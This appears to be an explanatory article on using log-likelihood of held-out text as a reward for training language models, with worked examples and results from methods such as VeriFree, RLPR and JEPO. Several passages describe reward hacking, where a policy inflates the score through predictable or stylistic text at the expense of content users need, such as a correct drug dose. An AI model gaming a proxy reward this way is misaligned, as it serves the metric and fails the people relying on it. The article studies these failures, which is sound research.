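# Predictive loss as a training reward for language models, and where it departs from helpfulness

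## What does it mean to reward a language model by predictive loss?

A language model estimates the probability of each possible next word in a text. Predictive loss measures how badly those estimates fit an existing text. Developers have long used it to train and compare language models, and more recently researchers have also used it as a reward. The model being trained writes something, such as a chain of reasoning, a plan or a piece of advice. The researchers then place that writing before an existing text and measure how much easier the text becomes to predict. The greater the improvement, the more training encourages similar writing. This reward doesn't rely on human ratings or on a program that checks whether the writing is correct.

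The hope is that writing that makes a good text predictable will also be good. This depends on what the probabilities measure and which text they describe.

### Token probabilities, log-likelihood and perplexity

Language models process text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text (the context), the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the context "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats.

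The same probabilities can score an existing text. We run the model over the text and record the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, each taking into account the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is the product, 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. Such products shrink quickly as texts get longer, so in practice people use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-likelihood of the text is the logarithm of its probability, here ln 0.1 = −2.30. Predictive loss, also called negative log-likelihood (NLL), is the same number with the sign reversed, so here it is 2.30 nats, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. The three tokens contribute 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22 nats, so more than half of the loss comes from the second token, to which the model gave the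 lowest probability.

A long text will usually have a larger NLL than a short one, even if it is predictable. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the exponential of the average NLL per token, which in the example is exp(2.30 / 3) = 2.15. Roughly, the model is as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely options. Lower NLL and lower perplexity both mean better prediction. Jurafsky and Martin note that perplexity depends on the number of tokens, so it is hard to compare models that split text into tokens differently. This matters less when the score is used as a reward, because a single model typically does all the scoring.

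### Losses and rewards

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a loss, a quantity that training reduces directly. The model processes a huge body of text, and the loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token. Because the text is fixed and the probabilities vary smoothly with the model's weights, calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each weight to make the text more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same calculation to a smaller collection of instructions paired with suitable responses. In both stages, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, not from text it generated itself.

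A reward is a score given after the model has written a complete output. The score is a single number that doesn't show which tokens should have been different. Because the model chose those tokens by random sampling, the score also can't be differentiated back through them to the weights. Policy gradient methods get around this, where "policy" is the standard name for the model being trained. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the update as the direction in weight space that would make the sampled output more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the output was. The update makes the output more likely in future if that number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

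That number is usually the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of the policy's other outputs for the same prompt. Suppose a policy writes three reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) for one question, and the correct answer's log-likelihood is −1 after the first, −2 after the second and −6 after the third. Compared with the average of the other two, the traces score +3, +1.5 and −4.5, so the update makes the first two more likely and the third much less likely. Log-likelihoods are never above zero, so without a baseline the update would push to make all three traces less likely, though by different amounts.

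The scorer is the model whose probabilities determine the reward. It may be the policy itself or a separate model whose weights stay fixed. *GeneralThinker* (2026), a method for training models to reason, uses the policy itself. It keeps the reasoning that the policy wrote, replaces the policy's final answer with the correct one, and measures the probability that the current policy assigns to that answer. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes a case with a separate, frozen model, which scores outputs in a chemical language by how likely it is to reconstruct the original input from them. When the scorer is the policy, loss and reward are harder to separate, because one part of the update reinforces the reasoning and another part trains the policy directly on the scored text, much as SFT would.

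Training a policy to maximize a reward can move it far from the model it started as. The usual way to limit this drift is to subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Here it compares the policy with a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. In its common form, as Lambert explains, the penalty is heaviest where the policy assigns high probability to text that the reference model gives very low probability. A coefficient, often written β, sets the weight of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

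Lambert lists visible symptoms of this kind of drift: repeated text, sudden changes of language, many special characters, and mathematical reasoning that readers can follow but that ends in badly wrong answers. Even so, KL penalties have become less common in reasoning training, where a program can check the answers, and many implementations turn them off entirely. It is not clear that this practice should extend to rewards that no program checks.

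### What the likelihood reward scores

"Rewarding likelihood" can mean at least three things, depending on whose text the scorer evaluates. The distinction matters because each fails in a different way.

The reward can score an existing text, given the policy's output. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) study this version in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. Their policy writes a reasoning trace, and the reward is the log-probability of the reference answer from the dataset. They point out that any other continuation in the data could replace the answer. The policy can change only what comes before the scored text. The risk is that some contexts, such as a jumble of words the text will contain, make the text easier to predict without being useful to a reader.

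The reward can instead score the policy's own output, with a higher reward for text to which a language model assigns a higher probability. Because the policy chooses the text being scored, the easiest way for it to increase the reward is to write predictable text, and repetition is very predictable. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports an experiment in which a bonus of this type made responses more probable but considerably worse. The policy received the bonus only for responses that also passed an automatic check.

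The third candidate is the user's reply to the output. The policy can influence this reply but not control it. A predictable reply doesn't always come from a satisfied user, since "Thanks, that worked" and "that isn't what I asked" may both be easy to predict. A policy could also make replies more predictable by ending each message with a yes-or-no question.

The main subject here is scoring an existing text. Researchers have developed this version furthest as a substitute for answer checkers. It is also the most plausible proxy for quality, because the policy cannot change the text it is judged against.

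That claim depends on the text being held out, meaning that the policy did not write it and cannot see it when producing its output. If the policy wrote the text, the reward would only score the policy's own writing. If the policy could see the text, its best strategy would be to copy it into the output, because an answer is very easy to predict when the same answer appears just before it. In machine learning, "held-out" usually describes data kept out of training and reserved for a final test. A reference answer that is held out in the sense used here can still affect the policy's weights at every step of training.

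Jurafsky and Martin describe data contamination, in which test questions published on the web end up in a model's training data and inflate its results. Similarly, a scorer pretrained on the held-out text may give it a high probability whatever the policy writes. Partly for this reason, some methods use the log-likelihood gain, which is the log-likelihood of the text with the policy's output in the context minus the log-likelihood without that output.

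### Helpfulness, preference signals and proxies

Much of the current vocabulary for describing a good assistant comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They called an AI system aligned if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless". In their working notes on helpfulness, they say the system should clearly attempt the task or question as concisely and efficiently as possible, ask for details when it needs them, and redirect ill-informed requests. For example, if a user asks how to build a website in assembly language, a very low-level programming language, the system might suggest a different approach. In an appendix, they say more broadly that a helpful assistant always tries to do what is in the humans' best interests. They concede that all three criteria are at least somewhat subjective.

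Helpfulness is how well a response serves what the user wants and needs, which is different from how well it matches or predicts some text. If the dataset's answer to the assembly-language question is a tutorial in assembly, a response that talks the user out of the idea may be more helpful even though it makes the stored answer harder to predict. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about honesty when they say it is not enough for a system to imitate the responses one would expect from a humble and honest expert.

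The established way to train a language model for helpfulness uses a preference signal, which is either people's judgements of which of two responses is better or the scores of a reward model, a second model trained to predict those judgements. Askell and colleagues collected these judgements by showing users two responses at each turn of a conversation and typically asking them to pick the more helpful and honest one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

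These quantities are all proxies for helpfulness, meaning measurable quantities that one optimises in place of the one that matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) formalises this by having the policy train on a proxy for a true reward that nobody can access. Lambert likewise describes RLHF as optimising a proxy reward for human preferences. Preference signals and predictive loss can therefore both be over-optimised, which means that pushing the proxy further stops improving the real goal or begins to damage it (often summarised as Goodhart's law). Predictive loss seems to be the less direct proxy, because a preference judgement is at least about the response, whereas a likelihood describes some other text.

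### Why use such a reward

One reason is that text is plentiful. Jurafsky and Martin describe an English web corpus of 156 billion tokens and another open collection of three trillion. The reward model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, used about 33,000 prompts. Tokens and prompts are different units, but the gap is large however they are converted. Human feedback is also expensive to expand, and Askell and colleagues were already looking for ways to use less of it because of its complexity and potential cost.

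The signal is also denser than the main alternative to human judgement, which is a program that checks the answer and returns 1 or 0. Suppose a policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. In a batch of eight, all the attempts will score zero more than 99% of the time, so each will equal the baseline and the policy will learn nothing. The log-likelihood of the correct answer still differs between attempts, so it can rank eight failures by how close they came. *GeneralThinker* introduces its likelihood reward for this reason. The reward is still a single number for the whole trace, however, and does not score individual steps. It also takes little compute, because the scorer needs only one pass over the reference answer and the policy does not have to write an answer of its own.

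Checkers are available for mathematics with a short final answer and for code with unit tests, but not for many other tasks. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on training models to follow instructions, notes that many instruction-following tasks have no single exact check, because a response may meet some requirements and miss others. Long proofs and open-ended writing have the same problem. Such tasks may still come with a reference answer, which is all a likelihood reward needs.

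However, someone has to write the reference answers, and in the settings that *Soft-SVeRL* considers, they may be missing or insufficient. Kwiatkowski and colleagues remark that any continuation could serve instead. This is potentially very important, because using ordinary text would remove this last dependence on prepared data, but their own experiments all use prompts paired with reference answers.

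## What does a log-likelihood reward pay for?

Let x be the context, such as a patient's question, z the note or reasoning that the policy writes, and y the held-out text. If q stands for the scorer's probabilities, the log-likelihood gain is

log q(y | x, z) − log q(y | x)

where the vertical bar means "given". A gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, means that the note made the text twice as probable, and a negative gain means that it made the text less probable. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a method for rewarding reasoning during pretraining, use this quantity with a single next token as the held-out text.

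The second term doesn't depend on the note, so it cancels when training compares several notes on the same question. The gain then leads to the same update as the plain log-likelihood. Subtracting the term matters if zero is a threshold. For example, *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward for a reasoning trace to zero unless the trace makes the answer easier to predict than an empty trace does.

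### Entropy, error and honest forecasts

Different doctors would answer the same question differently, so a stored reply is one draw from a range of possible replies. Let p(y | x) be the true probability of each reply, meaning how often people would write it in that context. The scorer's expected loss is the average of −log q(y | x) over those replies. Because −log q = −log p + log(p/q), this average splits into two parts:

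expected loss = entropy of p + KL divergence of q from p

The entropy is the average of −log p. Even a scorer with perfect probabilities would have this loss, since people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. The KL divergence is the extra loss from the scorer's errors.

Suppose 70% of doctors would answer a question with "20 mg" and 30% would answer "10 mg". A scorer that assigns these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.61 nats, which is the entropy of the doctors' answers. A scorer that assigns 90% and 10% has an expected loss of 0.76 nats, and the difference of 0.15 is the KL divergence.

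Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probabilities. The decomposition shows that the logarithmic score is proper, because the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the forecast matches the true probabilities. Many natural alternatives are not proper. If the score were the raw probability of whatever the doctor wrote, the honest 70/30 forecast would average 0.58, while a forecast that gave "20 mg" a probability of 1 would average 0.70. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw the practical effect when they trained models on each kind of reward. The models trained on raw probability had much worse perplexity on the reference answers, whereas those trained on log-probability kept some probability on every plausible answer and so avoided being confidently wrong.

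A policy writes notes for the scorer and makes no forecast itself, but the same arithmetic applies. The average gain from a note is the scorer's KL divergence without the note minus its KL divergence with it, because the entropy appears in both losses and cancels. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove an equivalent result for single tokens, stated as a reduction in expected loss. Since KL divergence can't be negative, the average gain from a note can't exceed the scorer's KL divergence without it.

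If the scorer starts at 50/50 on the two doses, a note that moves it to the correct 70/30 gains 0.08 nats on average. A note with only "20 mg" that moves the scorer to 99/1 gains 0.68 nats when the stored reply gives that dose but loses 3.91 when it doesn't, for an average loss of 0.70. Over many questions, the reward therefore discourages unjustified confidence, but on any single question with one stored reply, the overconfident note is still more likely to score higher than the 70/30 note.

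However, the true probabilities here describe what people write. Suppose most doctors write "20 mg" out of habit, though newer guidance recommends 10 mg. The note with the highest reward still leads the scorer to assign "20 mg" a probability of 70%. What is true or would help the patient affects the reward only through its effect on what people write.

### Mutual information, as judged by the scorer

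The gain is a difference of logarithms, which equals log [q(y | x, z) / q(y | x)]. In information theory, this is the pointwise mutual information between the note and the text, computed here with the scorer's probabilities. *MITS* (2025), a method for searching among possible reasoning steps, applies the same ratio to a question and a candidate solution. Averaging pointwise mutual information over all pairs, using the true probabilities throughout, gives the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

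If the scorer's probabilities are wrong, the average gain can be larger or smaller than the true mutual information. Each expected loss is a cross-entropy, which is always an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, but the gain is the difference between two such losses, and their errors may not cancel. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) makes the general point that estimates of this form are not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound.

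The policy writes its note from the context, without seeing the held-out text. If it has not trained on the question and has no search tool or other outside source, its note can't contain any information about the text that was not already available from the context. The mutual information between note and text, given the context, is then exactly zero. With a perfect scorer, every reward would be zero, because no note could improve its predictions. Positive rewards occur because real scorers don't infer everything that the context implies.

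*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to a restricted set of predictors. Usable information is the amount by which an extra input lowers the smallest expected loss that any predictor in the set can achieve. If the set contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to Shannon's. The paper gives the example of an opponent's encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, the messages contain full information about the opponent's plans because unlimited computation would reveal them, even though they are useless to anyone who can't break the code.

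Under this definition, computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message adds no Shannon information but makes the plans in it far easier to predict. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the theory to test datasets, describes such processing as making existing information more usable. A reasoning trace can likewise make an equation's solution easier to predict when the solution follows from the equation but may be too hard for the scorer to find in one step.

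The reward doesn't exactly match usable information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues choose the best predictor separately with and without the extra input, and they require that predictors be able to ignore that input, so usable information is never negative on average. A training reward uses a given scorer, which may be unable to ignore a misleading note, so its average gain can be negative. In the original theory, usable information can also be negative for individual examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains these as cases where the model would predict better by ignoring the input.

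### Many small gains against one important one

Like the log-likelihood itself, the gain adds up over tokens. Each token counts according to how much its log-probability changed, whatever its meaning.

Suppose the held-out text is a doctor's reply of 39 tokens, one of which gives the dose of a drug. Note A describes the reply as courteous and reassuring, with short sentences. It raises the log-probability of each of the other 38 tokens by only 0.1 nats (a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.55) and has no effect on the dose token. Note B gives the right dose where the scorer had predicted a different number, which raises the probability of the dose token from 0.05 to 0.8 and leaves the other tokens unchanged.

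Note A gains 38 × 0.1 = 3.8 nats. Note B gains ln(0.8 / 0.05) = ln 16 = 2.77 nats. Note A's reward is therefore about one nat higher, although a patient needs note B.

If the policy wrote only these two notes and training compared them with each other, the update would make note B less likely. If the batch also contained two useless notes that each earned zero, training would reinforce both A and B, but A almost twice as strongly. The policy could also write a single note that does what both A and B do, which would earn about 6.6 nats if the gains add. Useful content can therefore still raise the reward, but including the correct dose raises it about as much as making 28 tokens slightly more predictable. A policy that has limited space, or that discovers the stylistic gains first, may leave the dose out.

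Longer texts make the imbalance worse. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses medical questions whose reference answers average 116 tokens. At that length, a note on tone would need to add only 0.024 nats per token to match the gain from the corrected dose. That figure unrealistically assumes that every token gains equally. Wang and colleagues found that most tokens in reference answers were already easy for a fine-tuned model to predict, while a few were very uncertain. A token with a probability of 0.97 can gain at most 0.03 nats, so most of the stylistic gains would have to come from the less certain tokens.

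Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues report a real case that resembles the dose example. They asked a model to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments, sampled 16 outputs and ranked them by hand. One reasoning trace correctly worked out that a section had moved and adjusted the paragraph, but omitted some section numbers. Another gave up. The plain sum of log-probabilities ranked the trace that gave up higher, mainly because the good trace made the single token "2" less likely. Only three tokens in the reference revision varied noticeably with the reasoning. They chose this single case as an illustration, but after inspecting tens of questions across their datasets, they estimate that such tokens typically make up about 2–3% of a reference answer, and often less than 1% for legal contracts.

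They also work out how quickly the signal fades as the text gets longer. Suppose one token's log-likelihood depends on the quality of the reasoning, and those of the other tokens fluctuate a little for unrelated reasons. If the fluctuations are independent, they partly cancel, and making the text four times longer halves that token's influence on the ranking. If they tend to move together, its influence falls to a quarter. A note about tone has this second effect because it shifts the log-likelihoods of all the stylistic tokens in the same direction.

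### The scorer's knowledge and the text's faults

The 2.77 nats for note B depend on what the scorer could already predict. If a better-informed scorer had given the correct dose a probability of 0.7 from the start, the same note would have received ln(0.8 / 0.7) = 0.13 nats, though the patient would need the correction just as much. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* calls usable information "observer-relative", and in this reward the observer is the scorer. A warning that every medical text contains will receive almost no reward, even if this patient has never heard it. A correct explanation that the scorer can't use will also receive almost none.

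When the policy is also the scorer, this reference point changes during training. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compute the probability without a note using a slowly updated average of the policy's past weights. They say the current model would drift too far from a frozen copy, while a copy with no lag would push the gain towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

The reward also favors predicting any mistakes in the held-out text. Suppose the stored reply gives the wrong dose, and the scorer assigns it a probability of 0.3. A note with the right dose might cut this to 0.02, which lowers the reward by 2.7 nats. Training would then discourage a correction about as strongly as it encouraged one in the original example.

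Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues tested how much the quality of the references matters by replacing the original ones with answers from another language model. They measured how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's outputs to the untrained model's. With the replacements, the win rate fell from 63.7% to 57.4% on paragraph revision and from 57.6% to 55.1% on medical questions. Training still helped with these weaker references, but they were the best of four attempts by a capable model and presumably mostly correct, so the experiment provides little evidence about references that are consistently wrong about the most important facts.

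A correct answer can also lose reward if it is worded differently from the stored one. If the reply says "two 10 mg tablets" and the note says "20 mg", the note could make the stored wording less likely. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how sensitive likelihood is to such variations by comparing an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with one where they are 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The first token's probability differs by only four percentage points, as it might between synonyms, but the probability of the whole answer differs by a factor of five. That is a difference of 1.61 nats in log-likelihood, more than half the value of the corrected dose.

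Over a large dataset, each valid wording would receive reward in proportion to how often people use it, so mainly unusual answers would be penalized. But with only one reference per question, any other valid wording may receive a low reward. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest averaging the reward over several valid references but leave this to future work.

### Can different weights rescue the dose?

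Researchers have proposed several ways to combine token probabilities into a reward. The table applies them to the two notes, assuming all 38 stylistic tokens start at a probability of 0.5. The units differ between rows, so only the two numbers within a row can be compared.

| How the reward combines tokens | Gain from note A (tone) | Gain from note B (dose) | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | 3.80 | 2.77 | A |
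| Average log-probability per token | 0.097 | 0.071 | A |
| Average probability per token | 0.051 | 0.019 | A |
| Probabilities weighted by −log of the starting probability | 1.39 | 2.25 | B |
| Probabilities divided by the starting probability | 4.0 | 15.0 | B |
| Probabilities weighted by variation between notes | 0.050 | 0.038 | A |
| Log-probability of the dose alone | 0 | 2.77 | B |

Averaging over tokens divides both gains by 39, so their order stays the same. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that averaging only changes how much each answer in the dataset counts relative to the others. It would be the right fix if the problem were that long answers dominate short ones. Yu and colleagues add that dividing by length is redundant in GRPO, a common training method that already rescales the rewards for each question.

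Using the average probability instead of the logarithm, as Yu and colleagues do, reduces the penalty for synonyms but makes the dose example worse, because it removes the extra reward for raising the probability of an improbable token. Still, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues found that average probability worked better than average log-probability on all four of their datasets. Their explanation is that very improbable tokens usually reflect quirks of style or formatting, and the logarithm turns trivial changes in their probabilities into large swings, just as it would for a rare dose.

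Wang and colleagues also tried the geometric mean of the token probabilities, arguing that one token with a probability near zero would greatly lower the whole reward. For a single text, the geometric mean always ranks notes in the same order as the sum of log-probabilities, so note A still ranks first. One unlikely token also has little effect at this length, since a dose token with probability 0.05 lowers the geometric mean of a 39-token reply by only about 7%.

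Their other proposal gives more weight to tokens that were hard for the model to predict without reasoning. Both versions in the table favour note B. In their experiments with Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, weighting by −log of the starting probability gave an average score of 56.2 over nine benchmarks, against 50.8 for average probability and 46.0 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With a Mistral model, however, the geometric mean scored slightly higher. These benchmarks mostly test reasoning and factual questions, where the hard tokens are probably often the important ones.

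The method assumes that difficulty indicates importance, but an odd turn of phrase can be hard to predict without being important. If a note on tone raised the probability of one such phrase from 0.001 to 0.02, dividing the increase by the starting probability would give a gain of 19, which is more than the gain for the corrected dose.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues look instead for tokens whose probability varies between the policy's own outputs. They weight each token in proportion to e^(ωσ), where σ is the standard deviation of its probability across the outputs and ω controls how sharply the weights differ. To apply this to the table, suppose half the outputs resemble note A and half resemble note B. The dose's probability then has a standard deviation of 0.375, against 0.026 for each stylistic token. With ω at 2, the highest value they recommend, the dose gets about twice the weight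 of a stylistic token, and note A still scores higher. Note B would score higher with ω above about 2.8, but they warn that values above 4 magnify noise.

Their method also treats all probabilities above roughly 0.85 as equal, because small changes in tokens that are already predictable carry little information. This step can matter more in this example, since note A would have received no reward if the stylistic tokens had started above that level.

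This weighting had a win rate of 57.8% on paragraph revision, compared with 54.3% for average probability, and 54.2% compared with 52.3% on medical questions. The gains are modest, and the judge was again a language model. The method also works only if some of the policy's outputs address the dose. If none do, the dose token's probability hardly varies, so the token gets one of the lowest weights, however important it is.

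Scoring only the dose solves the example, since note A then gets no reward. Short reference answers have a similar effect without special weighting, because most of their tokens matter. On financial questions with answers of about six tokens, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues measured nearly the same accuracy with variance weighting (67.1%) as with average probability (66.8%).

But someone has to identify the dose in each reply and confirm that it is right. They must also decide that nothing else in the reply deserves credit, not even a warning about other medicines or advice on when to call a doctor. For a medical reply, this takes much of the expert judgement that the reward was supposed to avoid. Once the correct number is marked, a simple program could check a policy's stated dose against it.

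## Does rewarding reasoning by the likelihood of a known answer work?

Researchers have tested likelihood rewards most thoroughly on questions that come with a reference answer. The policy writes a reasoning trace and gets a higher reward if the trace makes that answer more probable. For short answers, which a program can also check, this trains models about as well as rewarding correct answers directly. The evidence is much weaker for long answers such as proofs, where the policies in one broad comparison almost entirely stopped reasoning.

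### One training step

Suppose the question is a word problem about apples and the reference answer is 6. A training step then works as follows:

1. The policy samples several reasoning traces, each of which stops just before the final answer.
2. A program adds the reference answer, 6, to the end of each trace. If the policy has already written its own answer, the program replaces it.
3. The policy processes each combined text once, which gives the probability of every token in the reference answer.
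4. The program converts these probabilities into a reward for each trace.
5. The update reinforces the traces that beat the baseline and discourages the others.

A tokenizer may merge the last character of the trace with the first character of the answer when the two are joined. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, end the trace one character early to prevent this. When they cut the text at the more obvious place, training became unstable.

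### Ways to turn probabilities into a reward

Let x be the question, z the reasoning trace, y the reference answer and π the policy's probabilities. If the answer has n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, their product P = π(y | x, z) is the probability of the whole answer. The main methods differ in how they use these probabilities.

| Method | Quantity that determines the reward |
|---|---|
| Answer checker | 1 if the policy's own answer is correct, otherwise 0 |
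| VeriFree | P |
| RLPR | average of p₁ to pₙ |
| Log-probability | log P |
| JEPO | log of the average P over a group of traces |
| NOVER | perplexity, P^(−1/n), where lower is better |

VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, is the closest to an answer checker. Suppose that after a certain reasoning trace, the policy would give the correct answer in 30% of samples. A checker returns 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree returns 0.3 every time. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree's reward doesn't depend on which answer the policy samples, and Zhou and colleagues prove that its updates are therefore never noisier than the checker's. The two rewards are no longer equivalent when a checker accepts several forms of the answer, such as 8/5 and 1.6, because VeriFree credits only the stored form. Adding the other correct forms to a mathematics dataset improved VeriFree's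 results slightly.

RLPR, from Yu and colleagues, averages the token probabilities of the known answer. It then subtracts the average the answer has without reasoning and sets negative results to zero. A reasoning trace that lowers the average therefore gets the same reward as one that leaves it unchanged. Without the subtraction, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, and by 2.4 on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems.

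JEPO, from *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), scores a group of traces together. The policy's overall chance of giving the reference answer is the average of P over the traces it might write. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of this average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. If two traces have P = 0.9 and P = 0.001, for example, the average of the logarithms is −3.51, but the logarithm of the average is −0.80. Rewarding log P for each trace separately therefore maximizes a lower bound on the logarithm of the overall chance, and this bound can be loose. JEPO's bound becomes tighter as the group grows.

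The difference affects how strongly training penalizes a failed trace. If each trace is scored by plain log-probability with the other trace as the baseline, the two traces get +6.8 and −6.8. JEPO instead credits each trace with the change it makes to the group's score, which gives +6.1 and −0.7 before rescaling. JEPO therefore penalizes a bad trace only slightly if another trace in the group succeeds.

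Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe NOVER, a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues, as using the geometric mean of the perplexities of the answer's tokens. A token with probability p has perplexity 1/p, so this mean is the perplexity of the answer. Ranking a question's traces from best to worst by this perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by the answer's log-probability.

### Why the update has two parts

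When the policy is also the scorer, updating its weights changes both the traces it writes and the reward that a given trace receives. The expected reward is a sum over all possible traces:

J = Σ π(z | x) R(z)

By the product rule, its gradient, which is the direction in which the weights should move, is

∇J = Σ [∇π(z | x)] R(z) + Σ π(z | x) ∇R(z)

The gradient of any probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this, and writing E for the average over traces that the policy samples, gives

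∇J = E[ R(z) ∇log π(z | x) + ∇R(z) ]

With the log-probability reward, R(z) = log π(y | x, z), this becomes

∇J = E[ log π(y | x, z) ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y | x, z) ]

The reinforcement term comes before the plus sign. The SFT term after it trains the policy to predict the reference answer with the trace in its context. Using a separate, frozen scorer would remove the SFT term, because the scorer's probabilities don't depend on the policy's weights.

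VeriFree's reward is P itself, and the gradient of P is P times the gradient of log P. Its update is therefore

∇J = E[ P ( ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y | x, z) ) ]

Here the SFT term is weak whenever the trace makes the answer improbable, which Zhou and colleagues consider an advantage. Suppose a trace about the apples concludes that there are 7, but the correct answer is 6. The log-probability reward penalizes the trace, but its SFT term still trains the policy at full strength to write "6" after reasoning that leads to 7. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that this teaches the policy to ignore its reasoning.

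Experiments by Tang and colleagues partly support this concern. On MATH, a collection of competition problems with short answers, they got better results when they multiplied the SFT term by 0.01 or less. They suspect that a stronger SFT term leads the policy to memorize answers whatever the trace contains. On proofs, however, they needed a multiplier of about 1. Their explanation is that a trace for a short-answer problem practically contains the answer, while a trace for a proof is more like an outline, and the policy must still learn to write the proof.

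JEPO's group score also reduces the problem. Its SFT term weights each trace by its share of the group's total probability, so in the example with P = 0.9 and P = 0.001, the better trace gets 99.9% of the weight. This doesn't help if every trace in the group is bad, because the shares always add up to 1.

### Long answers and vanishing probabilities

VeriFree's reward is the product of the answer's token probabilities, so it shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a Llama model with the log-probability reward, the average log-probability it gave reference proofs rose from −1.287 to −1.112 per token. The table applies this improvement to answers of two lengths, assuming for simplicity that all tokens are equally probable.

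| Reward | 4-token answer | 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.006 → 0.012 | 10⁻¹¹² → 10⁻⁹⁷ |
| Average token probability | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.28 → 0.33 |
| Log-probability | −5.1 → −4.4 | −257 → −222 |

The improvement makes the long answer about 10¹⁵ times more probable, but the probability reward is practically zero both before and after. VeriFree multiplies both parts of its update by this probability, P, so the SFT term is also practically zero and the policy learns almost nothing.

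Rescaling the rewards within each question isn't a reliable solution, because it can turn meaningless differences between tiny rewards into full-sized updates. This may explain why accuracy on TheoremQA fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%, when Yu and colleagues replaced the average token probability with the probability of the whole answer. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by training only on answers of fewer than seven tokens.

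### Results on short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards on two small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For short answers, they used about 7,000 training problems from MATH and about 39,000 from DeepScaleR, another mathematics collection. They sampled 32 traces per question from the policy and ran each experiment twice. Their checker gave 100 points for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for an answer it couldn't read, so it was slightly more generous than a 0/1 reward.

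They measured success in two ways. Greedy success is the share of correct answers when the model always picks the most probable token. Sampled success is the share when it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. These are the results for Qwen on MATH:

| Training | Greedy success (%) | Sampled success (%) | Perplexity of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.92 |
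| SFT without reasoning | 18.3 | 12.0 | 1.99 |
| Answer checker | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.25 |
| Probability | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.85 |
| Average token probability | 57.4 | 47.3 | 1.97 |
| Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.55 |

All four kinds of reinforcement learning more than double greedy success, with only small differences between them. The log-probability reward does much worse on sampled success because of the caution described earlier, which leaves some probability on every plausible answer. A policy that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 is always right with greedy decoding but only 60% of the time with sampling. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think random sampling also explains why Tang and colleagues found the plain log-probability reward weaker on MATH.

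Likelihood rewards seem to do about as well as the checker on greedy success, which is a good result for rewards that don't require checking an answer. The paper's conclusion that every likelihood reward beats the checker when the policy writes 32 traces per question is a little too strong, since the Qwen model scored 37.9% on DeepScaleR with log-probability and 38.3% with the checker. With only four traces per question, log-probability fell behind the checker in three of the four combinations of model and dataset.

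The experiments also show that a model can become more accurate without getting better at predicting the reference answers. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Qwen with the checker on DeepScaleR, greedy success rose from 14.0% to 38.3%, but the perplexity of the reference answers also rose, from 13.1 to 34.9, meaning the model predicted them less well. Tang and colleagues saw a milder effect with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose accuracy improved under checker training while its predictive loss on test answers did not. They point out that a checker accepts many ways of writing an answer, so the total probability of the accepted versions can rise even if the version in the dataset becomes no more likely.

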